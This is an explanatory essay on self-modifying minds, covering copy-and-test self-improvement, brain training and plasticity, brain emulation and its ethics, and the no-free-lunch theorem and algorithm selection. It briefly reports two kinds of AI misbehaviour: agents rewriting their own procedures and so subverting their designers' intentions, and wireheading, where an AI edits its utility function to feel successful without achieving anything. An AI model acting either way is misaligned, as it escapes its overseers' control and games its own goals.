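# Self-modifying minds and the search for better ways of thinking

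## What would it mean for a mind to rewrite how it thinks?

Self-modification is a change that a mind makes to its own workings, such as how it remembers, reasons or plans. Memorising a street map does not count, because it adds knowledge but leaves those workings as they were. Writers on the subject consider living brains, AI systems, and emulations (or uploads), which are hypothetical software copies of particular brains, detailed enough to think as those brains do. Programs that edit their own code already exist, and since 2025 researchers have been measuring how much the edits help.

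Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, wrote that a digital mind, his term for any mind that runs on a computer, could edit its source code directly or produce an edited version of itself. It could also experiment by making thousands or even millions of copies, changing each one differently, and testing them all intensively over a long period. It would then delete the copies whose changes did harm or did nothing, making room for new attempts. The idea of copying and deleting comes from Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, who expected that most alterations to an emulation would impair it.

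### The loop

Sotala's experiment has four steps: propose a change, build a variant (a modified copy made for testing), test it, and keep or discard it.

Proposing a sensible change takes some understanding of the existing design. Sotala thought an AI might manage this fairly easily, since its designers could make it legible and let it read its own design documents. An emulation would start from a brain that nobody designed and that science might not yet understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, had earlier divided a program's understanding of its own code into four stages. A program at the first stage can rewrite code without changing the underlying algorithm, as an optimising compiler does when it translates source code into faster machine instructions. A program at the second has simple beliefs about what a piece of code is for and can recognise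 what two differently built versions have in common. A program at the third can relate algorithms to some simple measure of usefulness and invent new ones. A program at the fourth can trace how its parts together produce intelligence and fit a new process in among them. Yudkowsky added that a program able to invent an algorithm may not be able to invent a better one.

A mind with no understanding of itself could still try to improve by guessing at changes and testing them. Evolution works this way, and Yudkowsky called it design-and-test with the intelligence set to zero. Guessing works poorly when several changes help only in combination. In his simplified example, the genes for retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve each occur independently in a fifth of a population, so the chance that a given animal has all five is 1 in 3,125. A designer who understood eyes would make all five changes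 at once.

Building the variant requires write access and hardware. Working on a copy leaves the original intact to try again if a change goes wrong, but running copies takes a lot of computing power. Sotala cites estimates of 10^18 to 10^25 floating-point operations per second to run one emulation in real time, and a million variants would need a million times as much.

Testing requires problems that can be scored. It also takes time because, as Sotala concedes, some changes may do damage that shows up only in the long run. A variant may also do well on the test problems and little else. Experimenters guard against this with a held-out test, a set of problems used only to check the result and never in the search for improvements. Sotala mentions an alternative to testing, a formal proof of what a change will do.

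The last step needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. The mind Sotala describes would delete neutral changes along with harmful ones, so it would lose any change that helps only in combination with a later one. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps variants of its self-rewriting programs in an archive, where a weaker variant still has some chance of becoming the parent of the next.

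### What there is to change

Suppose a mind plans delivery routes through a city. The smallest change it can make is to a setting. For example, it might compare fifty candidate routes before choosing one, instead of five. Its routes get shorter and its planning takes longer, but the procedure stays the same.

It could instead replace its method for solving problems. Suppose it finds a path by searching outwards from the depot, following every road at every junction until it reaches the address. With three onward roads at each junction and an address ten junctions away, it has up to 3^10, or 59,049, paths to follow. If it searches from both ends and stops where the two searches meet, each search goes only five junctions deep, and the total falls to 2 × 3^5, or 486.

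A module is a part of a mind specialised for one kind of information or task. The planner might build one that only spots bottlenecks on a map. In a city with a river and four bridges, every route between the banks has to cross a bridge, so the planner can plan the route to the bridge and the route from it separately.

A change to the cognitive architecture goes deeper, because it alters which parts the mind has (memory, perception, planning, learning) and how they connect. The planner, which used to compute a whole route and then drive it, might rewire itself so that its cameras and its memory of earlier trips inform its planning throughout the trip, even if every module and method stays the same.

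Finally, the planner could change the procedure it uses to modify itself. Until now, it may have made random changes and kept whichever did best on ten trips. It could instead start logging which kinds of change had helped and use that log to choose what to try next. Any benefit would come through later changes, so deliveries would not speed up immediately.

Paul Rosenbloom (2023), in *Thoughts on Architecture*, gives one definition of a cognitive architecture as a hypothesis about the fixed structures and processes that together form a mind. *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) cites a similar definition from the Institute for Creative Technologies, in which the fixed structures produce intelligent behaviour together with the knowledge and skills they hold. Both definitions treat architecture as the part of a mind that stays the same while the mind learns. If a mind can rewrite its architecture,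 that part is fixed only between rewrites.

Existing systems already reach some of these levels. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes Soar, an architecture from the 1980s that runs on rules of the form "if this condition holds, take that action". Soar can store facts and experiences, give more weight to rules that have worked, and write new rules into its rule memory, which comes close to editing its own program. The paper also covers language agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose their actions. These agents can save experiences and conclusions, adjust the model's weights (the internal numbers that training sets), rewrite their prompts, or add new skills as code. In principle they can also rewrite their procedures for learning and deciding, though in 2023 Sumers and colleagues knew of no language agent that did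 so. They considered any rewriting of procedures much riskier than storing facts, since it can easily introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

Zhang and colleagues have since built agents that do edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. These agents added, among other things, a persistent memory and a way of tracking performance, much like the planner's log.

### Algorithms, modules and motives

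Sotala sorted the possible gains by what the mind improves. The simplest is a better algorithm, which might run faster, use less memory or rely on fewer assumptions. An AI might find a paper describing an improved version of an algorithm it already uses, and switch to it. Sotala cites a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology as evidence that such gains can be large. Performance on a benchmark for production planning improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000, which is equivalent to the algorithms' performance doubling about every year for fifteen years. But human researchers made those gains, on a precisely stated mathematical problem where anyone can check whether an answer has improved. The figures are evidence that a respectable method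 can have a lot of room for improvement, but they don't establish whether a mind could find similar improvements in its own thinking.

Adding new modules is more ambitious. Sotala observed that a problem in its general form has infinitely many possible solutions, so a system with no predisposition towards the right ones gets lost among them. Many problems in computer science are intractable in general but easy in special cases with some useful property. A specialised module exploits that property, as the bottleneck-spotter exploits the river. Sotala concluded that a mind able to design its own modules might eventually outperform biological minds in any domain, even on equal hardware, and that improvements to a module for making modules would matter more than other improvements.

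The strength of this claim depends on what counts as specialised. Sotala follows the psychologists Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban, who define a module's domain by the form of the information it handles, regardless of subject matter. On this view, even the logical rule that infers "B" from "if A then B" and "A" is specialised, because it works only on if-then statements. This definition answers critics who point to general learning rules in animals, but it also makes the superiority of specialised modules less informative, because almost nothing counts as general. Yudkowsky also thinks that intelligence consists of specialised parts, but he drew a limit that Sotala did not. He doubted that a separate subsystem for each kind of problem could ever match the breadth of deliberate thought. The parts he had in mind serve thinking as a whole, the way a heart serves a body, and he gave the chess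 computer Deep Blue as an example of what problem-specific subsystems produce.

Yudkowsky proposed a module that would bear directly on self-modification: a sense organ for code, or "codic cortex", modelled on the visual cortex. Human programmers, he wrote, resemble a blind painter who sets down one pixel at a time. He based his account of what a sense does on research on colour. The reflective properties of natural surfaces vary along five to seven dimensions, and natural light varies along three. Human eyes have three colour channels, which are too few to tell all surfaces apart but just enough to recognise the same surface in sun and in shade. He concluded that a sense exists to pick out what stays the same, so a sense for code should perceive two versions of one algorithm as the same thing.

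His test case is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program computes the thirtieth number by calling itself to get the twenty-ninth and the twenty-eighth, and so on down. Another starts at the bottom and keeps adding. The programs look nothing alike but give the same answer. In its plainest form, the first makes about 2.7 million calls to itself, while the second takes about thirty steps. A mind that could see at a glance that the programs are equivalent and that the second takes far fewer steps would have found a better algorithm without searching for it.

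In an earlier mailing-list post, *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) said the organ would notice features of code, from low-level to high-level, but would not turn goals into designs. So it would help much more with proposing changes than with judging them. Code is also harder to perceive than a landscape, because one wrong character can stop a program from running, while a tree with a few wrong pixels still looks like a tree. Yudkowsky called designing such a sense very challenging for a related reason.

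The remaining kind of gain Sotala describes is a change in motivation. Humans procrastinate, tire and get bored. An AI might never have boredom at all, and an emulation could edit it out, or save a copy of itself while rested and return to that copy when it tired. Editing motivation changes what a mind wants as well as how it works. Many authors represent an AI's wants as a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. A mind that can edit this rule can make itself feel successful without achieving anything, a failure known as wireheading.

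### Learning, designing and self-modification

The line between learning and self-modification is less clear than the street-map example suggests. Practice changes a brain physically, and training changes a neural network's weights, which Sumers and colleagues count as know-how rather than stored fact. Learning and self-modification differ in whether the process that produces the changes can itself change. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the programs that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by playing against themselves. Their networks improved, but the learning algorithm, which people had written, stayed the same throughout.

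Yudkowsky made the same distinction between weakly and strongly self-improving processes. In a weakly self-improving process, whatever does the improving stays constant while the material it works on grows. His example is human culture, in which knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire but the brains acquiring it have hardly changed. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains make whatever is doing the improving more intelligent.

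Designing another system is also different from rewriting how one thinks. A mind that writes an excellent route planner for someone else is no better at engineering afterwards. Similarly, in many current AI systems, a meta agent rewrites a separate task agent that solves the given problems. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the meta agent is fixed, the task agent can improve only within the limits of the meta agent's design, and that adding another agent to improve the meta agent creates the same problem one level up. They instead combine both agents in one program that can edit any part of itself.

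Even there, the agents rewrite only part of the system. They change the scaffold, the ordinary program around the language model: its prompts, tools, memory and order of steps. The model itself is frozen, meaning its weights do not change. In the main experiments, the evaluation procedure and the rule for choosing parents also stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself up or continues without limit.

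That stronger possibility is called recursive self-improvement, in which each gain makes the mind better at producing further gains. Sotala describes an AI that improves its pattern recognition, which helps it notice and correct its own inefficiencies, and then uses the processing time it has saved to find more. The philosopher John Danaher, who assessed the paper in 2013 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), thought that Sotala's list as a whole made "a reasonably powerful case" that AI could hold a decisive advantage over humans. But he found the link from there to an intelligence explosion, I. J. Good's term for machines designing ever better machines, "a little sketchy". The objection is fair, because an advantage such as never getting bored can make an AI planner better than a human dispatcher without helping it redesign itself.

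Sotala also acknowledged that nearly all the advantages, apart from faster hardware and easy copying, depend on an assumption that minds are easy to understand and modify. He left open whether intelligence has a compact theory behind it or is a collection of accumulated tricks. If it is a collection of tricks, a mind could still improve itself by systematically trying out designs related to its own, but he expected this to be difficult and slow.

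## How far can a brain be reprogrammed, living or copied into software?

People can learn a new method for solving a problem, and when to use it, even though they can't edit their own neurons. To study how people choose between methods, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) taught 100 paid online participants two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort sweeps back and forth along the list, swapping any neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort combines short sorted runs into longer ones. Cocktail sort is quick on lists that are short or nearly in order, but it does badly on long lists in reverse order. In a fully reversed list of 64 numbers, all 2,016 pairs are out of order, and cocktail sort has to fix them one swap at a time. Merge sort places each number six times, for a total of 384 placements.

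The participants practised on eleven lists, none longer than 32 numbers. They then chose a method for each of a set of new lists, knowing they would have to carry out one of their choices. They chose merge sort 82% of the time on long, nearly reversed lists, where it was the better method. They chose it 30% of the time on long lists that were nearly in order, and 27% of the time on short ones. Overall, 83% of them picked merge sort more often where it was better than where it was worse.

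Several older theories assume that people track how well each method has worked on average. Those theories predicted that people would fail here, because cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists. In Lieder and Griffiths's own model, a person uses features of the problem, such as the list's length and disorder, to predict how well each method will do and how long it will take. The person then picks the method with the best predicted result after a penalty for time. Simulations of the model produced the sensible choice in 70.5% of runs, a lower rate than people achieved.

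This is a real but modest change in how someone solves problems. The experimenters supplied both methods, and whatever mental process the participants used to learn which one to use did not change.

### Does training the brain make it better in general?

A more ambitious hope is that practice can improve a faculty that many methods depend on. The usual target is working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In an n-back task, for example, a person watches a series of items and responds whenever the current item matches the one a set number of steps earlier.

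Jacky Au and colleagues (2015), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, pooled 20 studies of n-back training and found a gain on reasoning tests of 0.24 standard deviations, between three and four IQ points. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) pooled 145 comparisons from a wider range of working-memory training. They found reliable gains on memory tasks similar to the trained ones, but no convincing gains in reasoning, reading or arithmetic when the comparison group had also trained.

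The choice of comparison group matters because people who know they have had brain training may try harder on the second test. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Giovanni Sala and colleagues (2019) combined earlier meta-analyses and concluded that the average effect on tasks unlike those practised was zero after accounting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. Much of the larger estimate therefore probably comes from how the studies were run. Training makes people better at the tasks they practise, but so far it has not improved their general-purpose memory.

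### Can an adult brain reassign its parts?

Textbooks have long described a deeper kind of change in which, after an amputation or the loss of sight, neighbouring functions take over the idle part of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. If that were right, a brain could turn one module into another.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argued that the cortex does not reorganise at any age. They accept that experience strengthens and weakens existing connections. They count an area as reorganised only if it receives a new input (or, in motor areas, sends a new output), it performs a computation it does not perform in a typical brain, and both changes affect behaviour.

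One example comes from mice. Each whisker has its own small patch of cortex, called a barrel, which also contains some neurons that respond to neighbouring whiskers. When researchers destroyed one barrel, neurons in the adjacent barrels that already responded to its whisker came to respond more strongly, but other neurons did not switch to that whisker. The responses strengthened only after the researchers had plucked every other whisker, which forced the mouse to rely on the remaining one. A map that labels each patch by its strongest response would wrongly suggest that neurons had switched whiskers, when existing responses had only grown stronger.

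In the experiment hardest to reconcile with Makin and Krakauer's view, surgeons redirected nerve fibres from the eye into the hearing pathway of newborn ferrets. When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex had patches of cells tuned to the angle of lines, much as visual cortex does. After the researchers destroyed that area, the ferrets could no longer detect lights through the rewired pathway, though they still detected sounds. Makin and Krakauer accept that the input was new and that the cells responded in a new way. But they point out that the ferrets only had to notice a light, which takes no sense of angle, so the test did not show that the new tuning was useful to them. This is a fair reading of the behavioural test, though we don't know what a harder test would have found.

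Makin's group has since produced more direct evidence in adult humans. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025) followed three people from before they lost an arm to as long as five years afterwards. *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation* (Askham, 2025) reports that the participants moved their fingers, toes and lips in a scanner before surgery, and afterwards tried to move the missing fingers. The maps of the hand and lips stayed about the same. Ben Godde, a neuroscientist who was not involved, objected that the injuries that led to surgery might have changed the maps before the first scan. He also pointed out that the classic monkey experiments had mapped the cortex by touch, while these maps came from attempted movement. Makin answered that moving the lips also stimulates touch receptors, and that the lip map had not shifted.

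The strongest opposing evidence comes from people born blind. In *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review studies in which blind people's visual cortex becomes active during spoken language and mental arithmetic, and responds more strongly as the grammar or the sums get harder. They accept Makin and Krakauer's criteria as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, but doubt that strengthening existing inputs can explain a response that grows with grammatical difficulty. They do not claim that anyone has conclusively shown the visual cortex performing a new computation.

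Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024), in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*, go further, arguing that young cortex can take on different functions depending on experience. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compared scans of 475 infants with scans of blind and sighted adults. In the infants, activity in the secondary visual areas rose and fell more closely with activity in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and reasoning, than with activity in the areas for hearing, touch and movement. Blind adults show the same pattern, while sighted adults show the reverse. Sight may therefore change these connections more than blindness does, although correlated activity does not reveal what an area computes.

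This dispute is mostly about infancy. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroplasticity* limits large-scale takeover of a brain area by other senses to people who lost a sense at birth. That limit is slightly too strict, since Xiao and colleagues also cite some specific changes after later blindness, such as responses to voices in an area associated with faces. But neither side offers adults a way to deliberately convert one part of the brain into another.

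### Why living brains make poor test subjects

The amputation study also shows why it is so hard to experiment on a living brain. Nobody could save a copy of the participants' brains before their injuries and scan it later, so Godde's first objection has no easy answer. The researchers also scanned people who had kept their arms, but the comparison is rough because those people have different histories and different wiring. The scanner measures blood flow, which follows the combined activity of many thousands of neurons, and it cannot change the connections between them. The research is also slow, and the longest follow-up took five years.

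Feedback is also slow in ordinary learning. A University of Cambridge release on Makin and Krakauer's paper describes recovery after injury as "a slow, incremental journey, demanding persistent effort and practice". Someone who tries a new way of studying for a year can't go back and try the alternative from the same starting point, so they may never find out whether the method or the extra year made the difference.

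### What would change for an emulation

Shulman's copying and testing would remove these obstacles, because an emulation would be a file that its owner could save and restore. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a change improves concentration. She makes two copies of a saved mind, edits one, and gives both the same week of work, with the same inputs and the same random numbers driving the simulation. Any difference between them comes from the edit. She could also record every simulated neuron in both copies and find when they diverged. If the hardware ran the copies at a hundred times human speed, a five-year follow-up would take about 18 days.

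Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest as a safeguard that an earlier saved version of a mind could observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. This would be especially useful for edits to motivation, because a mind that has come to want something new may not want to change back. They also warn that an attacker with the same access could experiment on exact copies to find a psychological weakness, then exploit it in every other copy of that mind.

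The experimenter would still not know what to edit. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. If a million copies each tested a change to a different synapse every day, trying them all would take more than 270,000 years. Nearly every test would show nothing, because a single synapse rarely matters much.

The experimenter could do better with coarser edits. Sotala, citing Shulman, suggests that an emulation might mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic engineering. A drug acts on every cell that carries a certain receptor, so simulating one takes only a few settings. Trying fifty receptor types at twenty strengths each would take a thousand copies. Such searches don't require a theory of the mind, and they could well find something useful, since drug developers have never been able to test on identical subjects. But the results would probably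 look like better drugs. To add a new module or improve a method of reasoning, the experimenter would have to know which cells do the existing work and what output the rest of the brain needs from them. A map of the brain can easily mislead here, as with the mouse whiskers. An editor who trusted the labels and removed the barrel for one whisker would also remove cells that respond to neighbouring whiskers.

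### Would the useful changes be few and small?

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a society of brain emulations that arrives before anyone understands brains well enough to redesign them. He expects engineers to find some worthwhile tweaks early on and then meet diminishing returns, because the brain is a large, tangled product of evolution. His emulations therefore remain recognisably human, and their economy grows mostly by copying the most productive people and running them fast.

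Hanson's own figures weaken this forecast. He guesses that the era might last only a year or two of calendar time, and that a typical emulation would run at about a thousand times human speed. Its neuroscientists would then have a thousand years or more to work on subjects they can save, copy and inspect. Hanson can reply that research also has diminishing returns, and that a thorough understanding of the brain would end the era. But then his forecast describes only the early stage of emulation and sets no lasting limit on it.

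Another defence is that nearby designs have already arisen in evolution and lost out. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg examine this idea in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009) and advise anyone proposing an enhancement to ask why it has not already evolved. Sometimes there is a good answer. For example, a biological brain has to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, but an emulation does not. Sotala notes that brain size seems to correlate with intelligence within rats, within humans and across species, and takes this as a hint that more parallel processing power could make a mind more intelligent. It is only a hint, because a larger brain grows up with its extra neurons, while an engineer who adds neurons to an adult emulation has to decide what to connect them to.

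Hanson seems right about the first emulations. His case weakens the longer researchers have to study them.

### How close is anyone to an emulation?

An emulation needs a wiring diagram of the brain, called a connectome, and a model of how each neuron responds to its inputs. Biologists have had the diagram for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but it has turned out not to be enough. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the others. The signals spread differently from what the wiring predicted, in part because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with.

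The fruit fly is the largest adult animal for which researchers have both a whole-brain wiring diagram and a simulation that predicts behaviour. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) maps about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses in one female fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Philip Shiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation based on the fly's wiring, in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The number of synapses sets the strength of each connection, and the neuron's chemical messenger determines whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. When the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The simulation also predicted which neurons take part in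 feeding and in cleaning the antennae, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of the predictions.

This is an impressive result for such a simple model, which gives every neuron the same electrical properties. But feeding and grooming are largely inborn, and the model does not learn. The result shows that wiring alone explains some reflexes, but not whether a scan would preserve what a particular fly has learned. A scan used to copy a person would need to preserve what that person had learned.

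Copying a mammal's brain is much further off. The MICrONS consortium (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, less than one per cent of the whole, containing more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. The team had recorded the activity of some 75,000 of these neurons while the mouse watched videos. Late in 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated an entire mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They built the simulation from general data on cell types and connections, so it is not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex, and it did not reproduce a mouse's behaviour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as a fly's.

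### Is it acceptable to make minds in order to test them?

If emulations arrive, the experiment that Sotala and Shulman describe would create a great many minds and delete most of them. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious, and that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. On that view, a million variants tested for one week would live through about 19,000 years in total. If most alterations do harm, as Shulman expected, the variants would spend much of that time confused or distressed before most were deleted. Bostrom and Shulman list "frequent killing and replacement" among the practices in today's AI training that would be extremely unethical if used on humans.

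Some philosophers, most famously John Searle, deny that emulations would be conscious, because they think running the right program is not sufficient for having a mind. Bostrom and Shulman reject this position. Even someone who finds it plausible would need to be very sure of it before starting a million tests.

Consent seems a more promising answer, since the original person could agree to the experiment before being copied and each copy would remember agreeing. But an edited copy may no longer agree. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that consent is unreliable when someone has engineered it, or when one unusually compliant person can be copied into a huge workforce. A test programme would have good reason to choose such a person as its original.

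Others dispute that deletion is death. Hanson imagines emulations that split off short-lived copies for tasks of a few hours, and suggests that they might come to see the end of such a copy as something like forgetting an afternoon. This is persuasive for a copy that has barely diverged from an original who lives on, but much less so for a variant that has spent a year becoming someone else. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the final state of each instance of today's most advanced AI systems where possible, so that it could be revived later, and suggest that about 0.1% of the cost of running the system would be reasonable to spend on this. Under the same policy, test copies would be paused indefinitely instead of deleted.

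Storage does not reduce suffering during the test, however. Bostrom and Shulman say that digital minds should spend the overwhelming majority of their time in states better than neutral and never fall far below neutral. An experimenter could move towards that standard by testing edits on simulated circuits before whole minds, using fewer copies, and stopping a run at the first sign of distress. But stopping early would miss the slow damage that Sotala warned of, because detecting it requires letting a damaged copy keep running.

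## Is there a best way of solving problems to be found?

The mind that Sotala describes would test variants of itself and keep the best. This makes sense only if some ways of solving problems can be better than others. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) seems to rule this out by proving that any two search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

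### The no-free-lunch theorem

Here, a problem is a finite list of options, each with a value that can be learned only by trying the option. A method is a rule for choosing which untried option to try next, given the results so far. Igel and Toussaint state the no-free-lunch theorem exactly in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Across all the ways of assigning values to the options, any two methods get each possible score on the same number of problems. This holds for any fixed number of tries and any way of scoring the values found.

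Suppose there are three closed boxes, each containing a 0 or a 1, and the aim is to find a 1 by opening at most two of them. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. Someone who opens box one first finds a 1 there in four of the eight cases. In two of the other four, the second box they open contains a 1, so they succeed in six cases out of eight. Anyone who opens the boxes in a different order also succeeds in six.

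Now suppose that box three always contains a 1, which leaves four possible fillings. Opening box three first succeeds in all four, while opening box one and then box two succeeds in only three. The theorem still holds, because this advantage is offset in the other four fillings, where box three contains a 0. In those, opening box three and then box one succeeds twice, while opening box one and then box two succeeds three times. Both orders therefore succeed in six of the eight fillings.

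A counting argument explains why no method can do better than another. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) sets out this argument for learning from examples. If m of n boxes are open and each box holds one of k possible values, k^(n−m) fillings remain possible. A given closed box holds a given value in k^(n−m−1) of these, which is always one in k, so the searcher learns nothing about the closed boxes from opening the others.

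This is a problem for a mind that chooses its methods by testing them. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines two scientists with the same set of learning methods. One picks the method that does best on held-out data, and the other picks the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible problems, their predictions are equally good. Wolpert points out that choosing by test results depends on an assumption about how the candidate methods relate to real-world problems, and that nobody has stated this assumption formally. He doesn't recommend picking the worst method, and doubts that any scientist would prefer to.

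### Real problems have structure

The theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, and nearly all possible problems are patternless. Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version for smaller sets of equally likely problems. It applies only if shuffling the options of any problem in the set produces a problem in the set. The three fillings with exactly one 1 meet this condition, so no order of opening boxes is best for them. The four fillings with a 1 in box three do not, because swapping boxes one and three can put a 0 in box three. With three boxes, 15 of the 255 possible sets of problems meet the condition, and with four, only 31 of 65,535 do.

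Nobody faces a set of problems drawn at random, so these fractions don't settle the matter. Igel and Toussaint's better argument is that in most practical problems, similar options have similar values. Swapping two neighbouring stops on a delivery route, for example, usually changes its length only a little. Shuffling all the possible routes would put very good ones next to very bad ones, so the result would no longer look like a delivery problem. The condition therefore fails, and some methods can be better than others.

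Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, extend this argument to learning. They measure structure by the length of the shortest program that can produce the data. At most about one in a million random bit strings can be shortened by 21 bits or more, but real data sets can be shortened a great deal. Different kinds of data also seem to share some of their structure. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed to recognise pictures. The networks still fitted the true labels better than random labels.

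Wolpert replies to such arguments that structure helps only a searcher who knows what it is. A searcher who knows that the boxes are rigged, but not how, has no reason to start with box three. He adds that people who appeal to simplicity assume that the world favours simple patterns. This is true, but everyone who learns from experience assumes something similar. A mind that refused to make any such assumption would have no reason to test its variants, because it could infer nothing about future results from past ones.

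The theorem also leaves out some of the improvements a mind could make. Wolpert and Macready count how many options a method tries but ignore how long it takes to choose them. The two Fibonacci programs described earlier always give the same answer, yet one is far faster, and nothing in the theorem prevents a mind from finding the faster one. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that can examine the problem itself, as a planner does when it reads a map. Finally, two methods can have equal averages even if one beats the other by a single point on ten problems and loses by ten points on the eleventh. A cautious mind would have good reason to avoid the method that risks the large loss.

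### Choosing a method for each problem

If different methods suit different problems, a mind may do better by keeping several and choosing between them. *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975) gave this task its standard form. The chooser measures some features of a problem, uses them to predict how well each available method would do, and runs the most promising one. Lieder and Griffiths's participants chose a sorting method this way, by looking at a list's length and disorder.

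Suppose half of a mind's problems are of type one and half are of type two. Method A solves 90% of type one and 20% of type two. Method B solves 20% of type one and 80% of type two.

| | Type one | Type two | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use A | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Always use B | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Choose correctly four times in five | 76% | 68% | 72% |
| Always choose correctly | 90% | 80% | 85% |

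Even an unreliable chooser beats A alone if it identifies the better method more than about 54% of the time. A mind with time to spare could also run both methods on every problem. This would take twice as much work, but if the methods' failures are independent, it would solve 88% of the problems, more than the perfect chooser.

The example also shows a flaw in the plan to test variants and keep the best. A mind that compared A and B on an even mix would keep A and delete B, losing the chance to go from 55% to 85%. The archive used by Zhang and colleagues retains weaker variants, so it would at least keep B available.

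Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2019) report in *Automated algorithm selection* that most computationally hard problems have no single best algorithm, but several with complementary strengths. A much-studied example is SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, or showing that none exist. Lin Xu and colleagues built SATzilla, a program that measures features of a formula, predicts how each of several existing solvers will perform on it, and runs the most promising one. At the 2007 SAT Competition, versions of SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze.

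Choosers do not always work this well. Researchers often measure how much of the gap a chooser closes between the best single method and a perfect chooser. In the example above the gap is 30 points, and the chooser that is right four times in five closes 17 of them, or 57%. In their report on the 2015 and 2017 competitions between choosers, Marius Lindauer, Jan van Rijn and Lars Kotthoff found that choosers performed very well on some collections of problems but had plenty of room for improvement on others.

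SATzilla can only choose among methods that people have given it. Hydra, a later system by Xu and colleagues, both chooses among solvers and builds new ones by adjusting the settings of a flexible solver. It gives a new solver credit only for problems on which it beats the solvers already in the collection. A method C that solved half of each type in the example would have the same average as B, but it would add nothing for a chooser that already had A and B and could tell the types apart. On SAT, Hydra's collections clearly beat the best individual solvers and at least roughly matched the best collections of solvers that people had designed. This is close to the experiment Sotala had in mind, although people chose the problem, wrote the adjustable solver and decided how to score it.

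### Methods that work on every problem

In the early 1970s Leonid Levin found a method with a guarantee for a very broad class of problems, those whose answers a computer can check. Levin search runs all possible programs side by side and checks their outputs. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the running time, so a ten-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time. The method guarantees that if a program of l bits would find and check the answer in t steps, the search will find an answer in roughly 2^l × t steps or fewer.

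The factor 2^l stays the same however large the problem gets, so in theory Levin search is as fast as the best program up to a constant, but the constant is enormous. For a 100-bit program, about a dozen typed characters, it is around 10^30. If that program took a microsecond to run, the search could take three million times the age of the universe.

Marcus Hutter published an algorithm in 2002 that avoids most of this slowdown on large problems. It searches through mathematical proofs for programs that provably solve the given kind of problem within a provable time limit. As it finds them, it works out their time limits for the input at hand and gives most of its running time to the one with the lowest limit. If t(x) is such a program's time limit on an input x, Hutter's algorithm takes at most

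5 × t(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t(x)) + c.

The constants d and c do not depend on x, so when t(x) is easy to calculate, only the factor of five matters for large enough inputs. But d grows exponentially with the length of the program and its time limit, and c grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A proof of 1,000 bits would fill about two lines of text, but 2^1000 is roughly 10^301, more initial steps than any computer could carry out.

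Hutter had a good reason to insist on proofs. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because for any program that solves one, another is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. The known examples of such problems are artificial. Hutter's algorithm avoids the difficulty by ignoring programs that lack a proof.

Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, objected that these guarantees conceal huge slowdowns. His theoretical design, the Gödel machine, could in principle remove some of them by rewriting its own code. He had also built a practical method related to Levin search that reuses parts of earlier solutions. It learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with 30 discs, which takes more than a billion moves. Reusing earlier work made the search about 1,000 times faster.

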